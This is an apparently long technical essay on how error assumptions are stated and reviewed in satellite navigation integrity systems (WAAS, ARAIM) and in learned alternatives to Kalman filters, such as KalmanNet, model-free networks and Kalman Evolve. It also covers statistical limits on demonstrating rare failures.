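The smallest zero-mean Gaussian that overbounds the whole mixture has a standard deviation of 2, which gives a limit of 10.7. Someone who knew the exact mixture could set the limit at 9.3. The overbound is therefore safe but somewhat looser than necessary, and it depends on knowing how large the rare component's errors can be.

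Walter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure a real error distribution down to probabilities of 10⁻⁷, so a panel of experts has to accept the tail model. The panel relied on physical knowledge, data from extreme conditions and simulation. Engineers can use physical knowledge to separate a mixture of errors into simpler parts. For instance, strong reflections mostly affect satellites near the horizon, so engineers can analyse those satellites separately.

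Trilles and colleagues describe a method that claims less about the tail. An engineer overbounds only the core of the distribution, states the probability that an error falls outside it, and assumes the worst about those errors. With ten error sources and an allowed risk of 10⁻⁷, that probability must be below about 10⁻⁸ for each source, which takes an enormous amount of data to show. Engineers therefore seldom use the method, and often assume instead that the Gaussian overbound holds for errors of any size.

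Relying on expert judgement where data cannot settle the question is a weakness, because experts can all be wrong in the same way. But their judgement is at least recorded as a particular number or distribution, which later evidence can contradict.

### How the ionosphere model changed

One WAAS threat model has a history of such corrections. WAAS estimates the ionospheric delay at points on a grid from measurements at its reference stations, and it can miss a disturbance between the stations or just beyond them. According to *WAAS and the Ionosphere* (2026), the threat model for these missed disturbances is a table of the worst estimation errors found in 25 years of data. The size of the error depends on how sparse and uneven the surrounding measurements are.

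Real storms do not always strike where the stations are fewest, so the engineers also delete stations from old records and recalculate the errors. In November 2003, for example, the stations recorded a severe disturbance just west of the Great Lakes. Deleting the 12 most north-eastern stations from that record hides the disturbance, which simulates a similar storm just off the coast.

The engineers have updated the threat model six times. In response to two extreme storms within five months of WAAS entering service, they added a detector in 2007 that withholds ionospheric corrections during the worst storms. In the same update, they replaced the original method of deleting data, which had cut off measurements more abruptly than happens in reality.

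Some updates removed excess caution. In early 2013, LPV-200 was available only 97% of the time at some places off the Californian coast, although WAAS was usually fully available across most of the country. Engineers found that the interruptions recurred with the satellites' positions and coincided with a sharp jump in the threat table. The jump appears to come from the simulated version of the November 2003 storm. In 2016 they added a second, less cautious table for quiet conditions and a detector that switches back to the first table when a moderate storm begins. An analysis of data from 2011 to 2013 indicated that WAAS could have used the quiet table more than 99.9% of the time.

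Reviewers should look closely at changes that shrink error bounds, since operators always have a reason to want smaller ones. When new storm data threatened to reduce availability in 2018, the engineers removed errors from the table that were already covered by another part of WAAS, which covers them by never broadcasting a bound below a set minimum. The argument seems sound, but the smaller table is safe only as long as nobody lowers that minimum. The engineers wrote this dependence down, so a later reviewer can check it.

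### Fixed and broadcast assumptions

WAAS needs a network of ground stations. An older method, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), works inside the receiver and compares the satellites' signals with one another. If leaving out one satellite changes the computed position too much, that satellite may be faulty. Aircraft have used RAIM since 1993, but only for horizontal navigation.

Early RAIM relied on fixed assertions about GPS accuracy and fault rate, according to the EU-U.S. Working Group C ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 2 Report* (2015). Manufacturers wrote these values into the receiver's software, so changing one meant updating every receiver. A reviewer could check these stated assumptions, but revising them was slow and expensive.

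Advanced RAIM (ARAIM) uses several satellite systems, such as GPS and Europe's Galileo, and is meant to support vertical guidance too. An Integrity Support Message from the ground tells the receiver which assumptions to use. They include:

- the standard deviation of the overbound for each satellite's clock and orbit errors, which the receiver works out from this message and the satellite's own broadcast
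- the largest bias in each range under normal conditions
- the probability that a satellite is faulty
- the probability that a single cause makes several satellites of one system faulty

The plan is to send updates occasionally for horizontal navigation and monthly or hourly for vertical guidance. If a new satellite system proves less reliable than expected, ground operators can send more conservative values without changing the receivers.

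The receiver lists the possible faults and computes a separate position for each one, leaving out the suspect satellites. It then compares each of these positions with the position from all the satellites. If every difference is below its threshold, the receiver finds the VPL by solving

2 tail((VPL − b₀)/σ₀) + Σ pₖ tail((VPL − Tₖ − bₖ)/σₖ) = allowed risk

where tail(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds u. The first term is the risk without a fault, and b₀ and σ₀ are the largest bias and the standard deviation of the normal position. For each fault k, pₖ is its probability and Tₖ is the threshold, while bₖ and σₖ describe the position without the suspect satellites. The threshold appears because a fault can shift the position by up to Tₖ without triggering the test.

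The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup works through a case with ten satellites from two systems and obtains a vertical protection level (VPL) of 18.3 m. One possible fault affects a whole system and has a stated probability of 10⁻⁴. Subtracting this fault's threshold (7.3 m) and bias (2.9 m) from the VPL leaves a margin of 8.1 m, or 3.3 standard deviations of 2.46 m each. The fault therefore adds about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the risk, half of the 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ allowed for vertical errors. If good evidence supported a probability of 10⁻⁸, this term would almost disappear and the VPL would be smaller.

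Faults across a whole system do happen. In April 2014, most satellites of the Russian system GLONASS were faulty at the same time.

### How the FAA checks the broadcast assumptions

ARAIM standards are still under development, but the FAA already publishes regular checks of the assumptions. Its *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring Performance Analysis Report* (October 2025) covers April to June 2023. The FAA collected signals with a worldwide network of receivers, calculated the range errors at 200 locations and compared them with the stated values.

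| | GPS | Galileo |
|---|---|---|
| Stated fault rate of a satellite | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| Stated probability of a common-cause fault | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Usual broadcast accuracy value | 2.4 m (92% of the time) | 3.12 m (over 99.9%) |
| Worst bounding ratio | 0.487 | 0.275 |
| Faults found | none | none |

The bounding ratio divides the standard deviation needed to overbound a satellite's observed errors by the value the satellite broadcasts. A ratio above 1 would mean that the broadcast value was too small. The worst GPS satellite needed a standard deviation of about 1.2 m and broadcast 2.4 m, a ratio of about 0.5.

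The lack of faults is weaker evidence. A GPS fault is a range error of more than 4.42 times the broadcast accuracy value, or 10.6 m when that value is 2.4 m, without a timely alert. About 30 satellites operated for 91 days, so a fault rate of 10⁻⁵ per satellite per hour predicts about 0.7 faults. At that rate, roughly half of such quarters would have none. The FAA therefore also tracks GPS faults since January 2008, a period in which the same rate predicts about 40.

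A record of this length cannot confirm the common-cause probability of 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to about five seconds in the whole period since 2008. That value depends mainly on the GPS operator's commitment. The FAA published its results more than two years after the quarter ended, but it says it monitors the satellites continually, so the delay probably matters most to outside reviewers.

The check also shows that a cautious accuracy value can rule out a service. In 2015, the EU-U.S. Working Group C ARAIM Technical Subgroup found that ARAIM could not support LPV-200 with an accuracy value of 2.0 m, let alone 2.4 m. GPS was already accurate to about 1 m, which would have sufficed with a normal number of satellites. But the operator would have had to commit to that accuracy, and the group expected operators to hesitate until they had a long service record.

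### Overbounds that are too cautious

A Gaussian overbound has to be wide enough for the rarest errors, even if nearly all errors are small. In the mixture above, 3% of the points almost doubled the limit. *Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with satellite data from 2020 to 2022. It simulated a day of navigation at 288 places around the world, once with Gaussian overbounds and once with overbounds built from a mixture of Gaussians.

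| | Gaussian overbound | Non-Gaussian overbound |
|---|---|---|
| GPS: VPL at most places (99.5th percentile) | above 50 m | below 45 m |
| GPS: cases with a VPL below 35 m | about 86% | 94.8% |
| GPS and Galileo: VPL at most places (99.5th percentile) | above 60 m | below 40 m |
| GPS and Galileo: cases with a VPL below 35 m | about 54% | over 92% |

With Gaussian overbounds, adding Galileo made the protection levels larger, although more satellites should improve a position estimate. The stated overbound caused the increase because Galileo's errors were usually small but occasionally large, and a Gaussian wide enough to cover the large ones greatly exaggerated the rest.

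The non-Gaussian method is not ready to replace the Gaussian one. With both satellite systems, LPV-200 was available 99.5% of the time in only 3.68% of the area studied, and 95% of the time in 62.55%. Both figures were zero under the Gaussian method. The calculation also took a median of 60 seconds on a laptop with both systems, while LPV-200 requires a warning within six seconds. Faster software might solve this. A reviewer would also have more to check, because a mixture has several parameters for each satellite and a zero-mean Gaussian has one.

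Earlier studies had concluded that Gaussian ARAIM with GPS and Galileo could support LPV-200 worldwide. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the assumed range errors. One of the earlier studies gave Galileo's clock and orbit errors a standard deviation of 0.96 m, well below the value Yan and colleagues derived from the recorded data. Anyone with the same records can check which value is more accurate.

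## Where the assumptions go when an estimator is learned

The designer of a Kalman filter has to write down a motion model, a sensor model, and the noise covariances Q and R. Training can replace any of these, and what a reviewer can still read depends on which ones it replaces. The designs in this table range from one that keeps every part of the filter to one that keeps none.

| Design | What goes in | What training sets | What comes out | What stays readable |
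|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter with optimised covariances | sensor readings | the entries of Q and R | estimate and covariance | everything, but Q and R may no longer describe noise |
| Network that predicts Q or R | sensor readings | the network's weights | estimate, covariance, and a new Q or R at each step | both models, and a log of each Q or R |
| KalmanNet | sensor readings | the weights of a network that supplies the gain | estimate | both models, the innovations and the gain |
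| Model-free network | sensor readings and control inputs | the whole computation | estimate | the list of inputs and outputs |

### Covariances trained for accuracy

An engineer who has recordings of the true state can calculate both covariances directly. R is the covariance of zₖ − H xₖ, the difference between each reading and the reading the true state should have produced. Q is the covariance of xₖ₊₁ − A xₖ. Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2023), in *Optimization or Architecture*, call this noise estimation and propose an alternative, the Optimized Kalman Filter. It runs the filter over the recordings and adjusts Q and R in small steps that reduce the mean squared error of the estimates. To keep each matrix a valid covariance, the method writes it as L Lᵀ, where L has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it. A filter with six states and four readings has only 31 numbers to train,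 and the software on the vehicle changes only in its values of Q and R.

If all the filter's assumptions held, the true covariances would give the smallest error and the two methods would agree. Greenberg and colleagues show that a single false assumption can make them disagree, using the example of a Doppler radar, which measures a target's position and how fast it approaches or recedes. The relation between that speed reading and the target's velocity depends on the direction to the target, so the filter has to calculate part of H from a noisy position. The error in H acts as extra noise on the speed reading, and this noise grows at least with the square of the target's speed. Noise estimation measures the radar's own noise correctly but leaves out this extra noise. In a simulation with targets at constant velocity, training made the filter's value for the speed noise about 13 times larger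 relative to its value for the position noise, and the mean squared error fell from 152 to 84.

The best value can also be smaller than the measured noise. In a simplified problem with lidar, a laser range sensor, all the noise lies along the line of sight and has variance r₀. Noise estimation gives r₀/2 for each axis, but Greenberg and colleagues prove that a smaller value minimises the error. An earlier version, *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (2021), reports that the optimised values outperform even the true noise covariance. More data does not solve the problem either. In one radar experiment, the filter with estimated noise became less accurate as the training data grew.

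An optimised filter therefore still has a printed Q and R, but an assessor who repeated the bench test could get quite different numbers without having found a fault. Training for accuracy alone also cannot determine the overall scale of the matrices, because multiplying Q, R and the starting P by the same factor leaves every gain, and so every estimate, unchanged. In the radar simulation, where Q was zero, the trained position variances were about a third of the true ones. Greenberg and colleagues multiplied the whole of R by three and found no noticeable change in the errors, although this would roughly triple the variance that the filter reports. A reviewer can correct the average scale with a consistency test. If the mean NIS is three times its ideal value, multiplying both covariances by three corrects the mean without changing the estimates.

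### Covariances predicted at each step

A single R cannot describe a sensor whose noise changes with the weather or the surroundings. A network can supply a new Q or R at every step, as in the vehicle filter of Ala and colleagues. The filter's equations stay the same, so a log can include the R used at each step, and a reviewer can compare it with the innovations or rerun the log with another value. But nobody has written down why R was 1 m² on one road and 4 m² on another, so the reviewer has to test the network's whole mapping from readings to R, including in conditions that the training data may not cover.

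Cameras also need a network in front of the filter, to turn each image into a few numbers, such as the position of a landmark, that the filter treats as its readings. *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to train this network. Engineers can train it separately, so that its output matches H x, and then measure R on held-out data. They can also train it through the filter, to minimise the error of the final estimate. R may then become another trained parameter, and the network's output adapts to the motion model used during training. The first method gives a reviewer physically meaningful readings and a measured R. The second may well be more accurate, but a later change to the motion model can make the network unsuitable.

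### KalmanNet

A Kalman filter uses Q and R only to compute the gain. *KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces that computation with a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from each step to the next. The written models still predict the state and the reading, and the filter still corrects its prediction by the gain times the innovation. The filter uses no stated Q or R and keeps no covariance.

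The network can receive up to four inputs:

- the latest reading minus the one before it
- the innovation
- the change between the two previous estimates
- the previous correction, meaning the estimate after a reading minus the estimate before it

Taking differences removes most of the predictable motion and leaves mainly the effects of noise. For training, engineers need recordings with the true state. They do not need the correct gain, which nobody knows for a nonlinear system. Training minimises the squared error of the estimate, and for one update the slope of that error with respect to the gain is

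2 (K ν − d) νᵀ

where ν is the innovation and d is the true state minus the predicted one. The slope is zero when the correction K ν equals d, so training moves the gain towards values that would have taken the prediction to the truth.

The gain can therefore compensate for errors in the written models too, such as a slightly misaligned sensor. This helps accuracy but makes the models harder to revise. In a Kalman filter, an engineer who finds a mistake in A can correct it, and the equations produce a new gain. In KalmanNet, the same correction could make the estimates worse, because the network has learned to offset the mistake. Shlezinger and colleagues expect any change in the models, even a known one, to require retraining. As a partial remedy, they mention a second network that adjusts the first.

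One version of KalmanNet has three memory units, which its designers intended to track Q, the predicted covariance and the covariance of the innovation. It needs about 25,000 trained parameters in a test where a simpler version needs about 500,000. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mercedes-Benz, reports that earlier tests found the stored values unusable as covariances, so a reviewer cannot read the covariances from these units. The training rewards only a good gain, and nothing forces the memory to hold the quantities its designers intended.

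### Why the gain does not reveal the error

In the scalar example, the gain is P/(P + R). If P and R are both 4 m², the gain is 0.5 and the error variance after the update is 2 m², a standard deviation of 1.4 m. If both are 0.04 m², the gain is again 0.5, but the error variance is 0.02 m², a standard deviation of 0.14 m. KalmanNet would make the same correction in both cases. A car that must stay half a metre from the kerb could rely on the second estimate but not the first.

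Klein, Revach and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty in Data-Driven Kalman Filtering for Partially Known State-Space Models*, give conditions under which the gain does determine the error. With one state and one direct sensor, rearranging the gain equation gives P = K R/(1 − K), and the variance after the update is simply K R. With a gain of 0.5, that is 2 m² for R = 4 m² and 0.02 m² for R = 0.04 m². The general version, which Shlezinger and colleagues print, is

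P⁻ = (I − K H)⁻¹ K R H (Hᵀ H)⁻¹

and the covariance after the update is (I − K H) P⁻.

To use this, an engineer has to know R, which KalmanNet does not need for the estimate. Entering 1 m² for R when the true value is 4 m² would give an error variance of 0.5 m² instead of 2 m². Klein and colleagues suggest estimating R from the training recordings. R then becomes a stated assumption again, which a reviewer can check in the usual ways.

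The sensor model must also be accurate, and Hᵀ H must have an inverse, which requires at least as many independent readings as states. Many vehicle filters don't meet this condition. The tracker in the Mercedes-Benz study, for example, has 11 states, but lidar and cameras measure only seven of them and radar only nine. If a car tracks its position and speed but measures only position, the product K R still gives the variance of the position error and its covariance with the speed error, but not the variance of the speed error. Klein and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

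Finally, the formula is exact only for the true Kalman gain. Suppose P and R are both 4 m² but the network supplies a gain of 0.3 instead of 0.5. The formula gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 m², while the real error variance is 0.49 × 4 + 0.09 × 4 = 2.32 m². This condition is probably the hardest to check, because nothing in the network's output shows that the gain is wrong.

When the conditions hold, the method can estimate its own error better than a Kalman filter with a wrong motion model. Klein and colleagues simulated a single state that shrinks by a tenth at each step, apart from noise, with noise variances Q = R = 1. KalmanNet's recovered variance matched the Kalman filter's. When both estimators were instead given a model in which the state halves at each step, the Kalman filter's variance understated its error, while KalmanNet's stayed close to its actual error.

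With the wrong motion model, the Kalman filter settles at a gain of 0.53 and reports a variance of 0.53, but its real error variance is about 0.89. The best constant gain would be about 0.72, with a real variance of about 0.71, and the formula K R gives a variance of 0.72 at that gain. The formula contains no motion model, so an error in that model does little harm to the variance estimate once training has found a good gain.

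### Estimators without a written model

A model-free network computes the state directly from the history of readings and control inputs. It does not predict the next reading, so it produces no innovations from which a reviewer could compute NIS. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, each network had about 100,000 parameters and learned to match the simulator's exact state. A reviewer can read the assumptions about motion and noise in the simulator's settings, but those settings do not show how closely the trained network follows them.

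The networks' narrow win in tracking a target by direction and their heavy defeat on the drone, both given earlier, were the extremes. For an object falling through the atmosphere, the chaotic Lorenz 96 system and a pendulum with several links, the best network's error was about 1%, 9% and 15% higher than the best classical filter's. The choice of classical filter often made a bigger difference. On the falling object, the extended Kalman filter had an error of 5.29 and the unscented Kalman filter 0.63. The unscented filter passes a set of sample points through the nonlinear equations instead of approximating them with straight lines. On the drone, its error was 8.0, higher than the best network's 5.7, even though it had the true equations.

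These figures exclude trajectories with extreme errors, which Liu and colleagues report separately. For a safety assessment, those failures may matter more than the typical error. The networks also needed plenty of data. When the training set shrank from 20,000 trajectories to about 1,000, the median error relative to the size of the state rose from 0.22 to 0.32 for one recurrent network.

Other designs give up different assumptions. *Neural Network State-Space Estimators* (Sun, Miao and colleagues, 2025) keeps Q and R but replaces the physical motion model with a small network that predicts the next position from earlier ones. The filter estimates the network's weights, 30 in one version, as extra states during operation. Q then includes entries for how quickly each weight may change, which no bench test can measure.

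Shlezinger and colleagues describe a compromise that keeps the physical model f and adds a learned correction g:

xₖ₊₁ = φ₀ f(xₖ) + φ₁ g(xₖ) + noise

Here φ₀ and φ₁ are trained weights, and a penalty during estimation keeps the learned part small. The strength of the penalty is a stated number that a reviewer can vary, though the penalty discourages large corrections without forbidding them. The learned part corrects lasting model errors that engineers would otherwise cover by inflating Q. They therefore have to re-estimate Q afterwards, which made the filter's reported uncertainty considerably more consistent with its errors.

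### Accuracy comparisons and their baselines

Greenberg and colleagues built a neural version of the Kalman filter for a radar problem, and it beat a standard Kalman filter on two sets of simulated targets. They then noticed that they had optimised the network's parameters for accuracy but not the Kalman filter's. When they optimised Q and R in the same way, the Kalman filter beat the network on both sets, so the network's advantage had come entirely from its training.

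Greenberg and colleagues list ten published studies that compare an optimised nonlinear estimator with a Kalman filter whose noise parameters were set by noise estimation or rules of thumb, or were ignored. In their view, none of the ten can show that the nonlinear design itself helped. The list includes KalmanNet, but the criticism probably applies to it less than to some others, because Revach and colleagues did tune their classical filters where they introduced model errors, usually by trying a grid of values. Still, a grid search can cover only a few parameters, and Greenberg and colleagues found that restricting the noise covariances Q and R to diagonal matrices can make a filter much less accurate.

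The gains from optimisation were smaller outside the radar example. The mean squared error fell by 18% when predicting pedestrians' positions in the next frame of real videos, and by 10% in a simulation of a self-driving car with lidar. The optimised filter also remained more accurate than the one with estimated noise when targets accelerated more or less than those in the training data.

The same doubt about baselines applies to the Mercedes-Benz study, published in April 2026. An earlier evaluation had found the original KalmanNet less accurate and less stable than classical filters on automotive radar data. Mehrfard and colleagues therefore built AM-KNet, which tracks other road users and has separate network modules for lidar, camera and radar. Another network adjusts these modules to each road user's type, motion and position relative to the car. A separate branch learns to output a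 covariance.

The designers built much of what they knew about the sensors into the training. Radar, for example, measures distance well and sideways position poorly. The designers encoded such facts by weighting the error that training minimises according to the sensor and the target's distance, bearing and speed. A reviewer can read these weights in the training code, but cannot tell from them how much the trained network relies on each sensor.

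The study used two public datasets of recorded traffic. The nuScenes data, from Boston and Singapore, include 4,810 test sequences recorded with lidar and cameras. The View-of-Delft data, from a Dutch city, include 346 test sequences recorded with lidar, camera and radar. The baselines were OAFuser, which estimates Q and R as it runs, and an unscented Kalman filter with several motion models.

| | AM-KNet | Unscented filter | OAFuser |
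|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes: mean error in forward position | 2.13 m | 4.35 m | 6.38 m |
| nuScenes: median error in forward position | 0.26 m | 0.26 m | 0.38 m |
| View-of-Delft: mean error in forward position | 0.27 m | 0.74 m | 1.20 m |
| View-of-Delft: mean error in sideways speed | 0.57 m/s | 0.34 m/s | 1.20 m/s |
| nuScenes: position NEES within the 90% range | 60% | 37% | 34% |
| View-of-Delft: position NEES within the 90% range | 59% | 45% | 33% |

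On nuScenes, AM-KNet and the unscented filter have the same median error, so their means differ because AM-KNet made fewer large errors. That could be valuable in traffic. But Mehrfard and colleagues did not tune either baseline intensively. Even without the largest 5% of values, the unscented filter's position NEES on nuScenes averaged 259, against an ideal of 2. Its errors were about eleven times as large as its covariance implied, which suggests it was badly set up for these data, and tuning would probably narrow the gap with AM-KNet. The tables also have a row labelled "KNet Base", but the text attributes its figures to AM-KNet without the adjusting network, so the study seems to contain no direct comparison with the original KalmanNet.

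Saketos and Xiao (2026), in *The Kalman Evolve*, tested the original KalmanNet against optimised filters, and it did poorly. On simulated radar targets that turn and accelerate freely, KalmanNet's root mean squared error was 151, compared with 102 for a Kalman filter with estimated noise and 96 for the Optimized Kalman Filter. On the simulated lidar problem, the errors were 14.8, 12.7 and 11.2, in the same order. A model-free recurrent network had an error of 20.2 there, worse than the 18.2 of the raw readings. KalmanNet beat the filter with estimated noise only on the simplest radar problem, where their errors were 100 and 109 respectively.

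Revach and colleagues, Greenberg and colleagues, Mehrfard and colleagues, and Saketos and Xiao each found their own method the most accurate overall when the written model was imperfect. Liu and colleagues, who had no method of their own to promote, found no consistent winner. A developer who wants to replace a classical filter to improve accuracy should therefore first optimise the filter's covariances on the same data.

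### Kalman Evolve

Saketos and Xiao's own method searches for a better filter but keeps the result as ordinary code. They prove that in idealised radar and lidar problems the most accurate estimate is not a linear function of the readings, so no choice of Q and R can make a standard Kalman update optimal.

The program Kalman Evolve starts from a Kalman filter with estimated or optimised covariances. A language model receives two filters written in Python and proposes variants. The program scores each variant on training data and adds the best ones to the pool of filters used in later rounds. The search takes from a few hours to three days on four powerful graphics processors, depending on the software that runs the language model. The vehicle would run only the finished function, which needs about as much computation as a normal Kalman filter.

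The discovered filters reduced the root mean squared error relative to the Optimized Kalman Filter by 12% on the freely moving radar targets and by 8% on the pedestrian videos. The reduction was about 2% on recordings from a wheeled robot on a university campus, where the test set had only three trajectories.

The filter for pedestrians has about a dozen lines. It multiplies the usual correction by a factor that depends on the innovations y:

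factor = ½ (1 + tanh(mean(y⁴) + std(y²)²))

Here tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from zero, and std is the standard deviation across the innovations. The factor therefore lies between ½ and 1. It is 0.53 when every innovation is 0.5 and almost 1 when every innovation is 2.

A reviewer can see from this line that the filter makes only half the usual correction when a reading agrees closely with the prediction and the full correction when it disagrees. This is the opposite of a test that rejects readings with large innovations, so a false detection far from the pedestrian would have its full effect. The result also depends on the unit of measurement, so the same code would behave differently in metres and in pixels.

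The code also computes the covariance with the filter's short formula, which is valid only at the optimal gain, and the factor moves the gain away from that value. With P = R = 4 m² and a factor of ½, the effective gain is 0.25 and the code computes a variance of 0.75 × 4 = 3 m², whereas Joseph's formula gives 2.5 m². The code multiplies Q by a second factor, which approaches zero when the innovations are small, so a reviewer no longer has a fixed value of Q to compare with a measurement.

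Saketos and Xiao acknowledge that they cannot fully control the search and that it may produce code that is hard to interpret. But an assessor could find each of these problems by reading the function, whereas finding similar behaviour in KalmanNet would take tests designed to look for it.

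## What reviewers lose when assumptions are implicit

A learned estimator can be more accurate than the filter it replaces and still be harder to review. Accuracy, safety and reviewability do not always change together. If the designer of the car's filter states R as 16 m² when the truth is 4 m², the position estimate gets worse, but the filter errs towards caution and anyone can see the wrong value. Stating 1 m² reduces accuracy by the same amount, but the car may then fail to slow down when it should. KalmanNet may lose no accuracy, but a reviewer cannot infer the size of its error from its gain, because the same gain can occur with a small error or a large one. Whether this makes a car less safe depends on what other evidence the reviewer can get.

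The table lists six things a reviewer can do with a well-documented classical filter and the extent to which each is still possible in three learned designs. In the first design, a network turns camera images into position readings for an ordinary Kalman filter.

| Reviewer's task | Camera network feeding a Kalman filter | KalmanNet | Model-free network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure one part on its own | yes, including the network's output | the written models, but not the gain | no |
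| Trace a requirement to the design | within the filter | within the written models | only to data and tests |
| Predict the effect of a new sensor | yes, unless it is the camera | no | no |
| Extrapolate to rare errors | for the other sensors | no | no |
| Notice in service that an assumption has failed | yes, from the innovations | partly, since the innovations have no stated covariance | only with a reference sensor |
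| Find the cause of an accident | as far as the network's output | as far as the gain | as far as the estimate |

### Measuring one part on its own

A reviewer who doubts R, the filter's measurement noise covariance, can test the sensor on a bench. A neural network that processes camera images can be tested similarly, by running it on images taken from surveyed positions and measuring its errors. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) treat a network as a sensor in this way in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by the European aviation regulator and the flight software company Daedalean. They then examine whether its errors meet the filter's assumptions of zero mean, known covariance and no correlation from one image to the next.

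A good test score guarantees none of these, because it shows only that the errors are small on average. Suppose a network's errors have a variance of 1 m² on 90% of images and 31 m² on the rest, which were taken when the sun was low. The measured R is then 4 m², which is correct on average but nearly eight times too small when the sun is low.

Errors may also be correlated from one input to the next. Cima and colleagues point out that a network that does badly on one image because it had few similar training examples will probably do badly on the next one too. Suppose a filter averages 100 position readings of a parked car, each with an error variance of 4 m². If the errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.2 m. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, the standard deviation would be 1.4 m. A reviewer can test for both problems, but has to guess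 which conditions to separate because nobody wrote down what the errors depend on.

Reviewers have even less to measure in KalmanNet's memory or a model-free network's weights. These have no units or physical counterparts, so no bench test could show that one of them is wrong.

### Tracing a requirement to the design

In conventional aircraft software, people write the design for other people to read, and each piece of source code traces back to a requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, contrasts this with machine learning, where the design is "not directly understandable by humans" and its low-level details do not trace directly to what the aircraft needs.

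With a classical estimator, a reviewer can trace between requirements and code in either direction. They can start from a requirement, such as ignoring satellite positions with a stated error above 3 m, and find the parameter that implements it. They can also start from a line of code, ask why it is there, and perhaps discover that the reason no longer applies. With a trained network, they can trace the requirement to work in rain to rainy images in the training data and to test results for rain. These records are useful, but a reviewer cannot tell from them which weights deal with rain or whether the network also does something nobody asked for.

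### Predicting the effect of a new sensor

If the car's predicted variance is 4 m² and its sensor's noise variance is also 4 m², the gain is 0.5 and the estimate's variance is 2 m². Before fitting a cheaper sensor with a noise variance of 16 m², an engineer can calculate that the gain should fall to 0.2 and the estimate's variance will rise to 3.2 m². If a learned gain stayed at 0.5, the variance would be 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 16 = 5 m², which is worse than the 4 m² the car would have if it ignored the sensor and kept its prediction.

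KalmanNet's gain depends on its inputs, so it might partly adjust to a new sensor. But nobody can calculate how much it would adjust without running it on data from that sensor, which the engineer must first buy, mount and record with.

Cameras are even harder. Software can brighten a dark image until its average brightness matches the training images, but Cima and colleagues warn that the result may contain less information than an image taken in good light. They recommend measuring properties such as brightness and contrast, stating an acceptable range for each, and testing how the network behaves across that range. This recovers part of what a sensor model provides, but only for the properties that someone thinks to measure.

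### Extrapolating to rare errors

Suppose that a landing system has made n independent approaches without a dangerous error. If the probability of such an error is p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a new procedure, and say it is valid for n above 30.

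Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁷ dangerous errors per approach therefore requires about 30 million approaches without one. A thousand aircraft making ten approaches a day would need more than eight years to complete them. A single dangerous error would raise the requirement to about 47 million. A system whose true error rate was exactly 10⁻⁷ would have only a 5% chance of passing the error-free test. To have a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be nearly 30 times lower than the claimed rate.

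The approaches also have to be independent and typical of future use. Thirty million approaches in clear weather are little evidence of how the estimator performs in fog. Retraining the network produces a new estimator, so the count starts again unless there is an argument that the old results still apply.

Hand-written software has the same problem. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can establish the reliability such software needs, even when several versions run side by side. Littlewood finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Reviewers of conventional software also have to rely on other evidence, including what they learn by reading the design.

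A justified error model greatly reduces the data needed. If engineers had good reason to believe that position errors were Gaussian with zero mean, they could estimate the standard deviation to within about 4% from 1,000 independent approaches. They could then set the error bound at about 5.5 times the measured value and claim a 10⁻⁷ probability of an error exceeding it. They would not need the other 29,999,000 approaches, because the Gaussian shape fixes how quickly large errors become rare.

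An error model is reliable far beyond the data only if the distribution it assumes has the right shape, which is why the WAAS panel wanted physical reasons for its models as well as data. An engineer can fit a Gaussian to a neural network's errors just as easily, but would have no comparable reason to trust it that far. Cima and colleagues describe isolated faults in which changing a single pixel might turn a wrong output into an adequate one. Nothing about the camera or the vehicle explains how often such faults occur or how large they can be.

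Bayesian statistics can include earlier knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test. A prior worth 29 million failure-free approaches would leave only about one million to fly. According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, informative priors are especially valuable when no failures have occurred, partly because priors meant to add no information can give different limits. One common choice gives a limit of about 3/n and another about 1.9/n, which correspond to 30 million and 19 million approaches. But someone has to justify the prior, and the knowledge that could justify a strong one is mostly missing for a learned estimator.

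### Noticing in service that an assumption has failed

Reviewers can check a stated value against later data. In building WAAS's threat model for the ionosphere, engineers look for delay errors larger than 5.33 times the standard deviation in the ordinary error model. According to *WAAS and the Ionosphere*, they first check the measurements by comparing three receivers at each station. When all three supply data, their results must agree to within 20% and within a fixed limit. After this check, a large disagreement between model and measurement is probably due to a fault in the model.

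A model-free network has no separately stated assumptions about the ionosphere, the tyres or the camera. If the vehicle has a better position reference, the operator can notice that the network's estimate differs from it, but cannot tell from the difference what has changed.

The operator can also check whether the inputs still resemble the training data. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, so engineers usually reduce it to a few quantities before comparing. A change in the brightness distribution shows that the images have changed, but they may still differ in other ways when it stays the same, so Cima and colleagues treat such tests as evidence rather than definite answers.

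### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. It carried two identical inertial reference systems, which calculated its orientation and speed from gyroscopes and accelerometers. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a number that became too large for the software in both units to handle.

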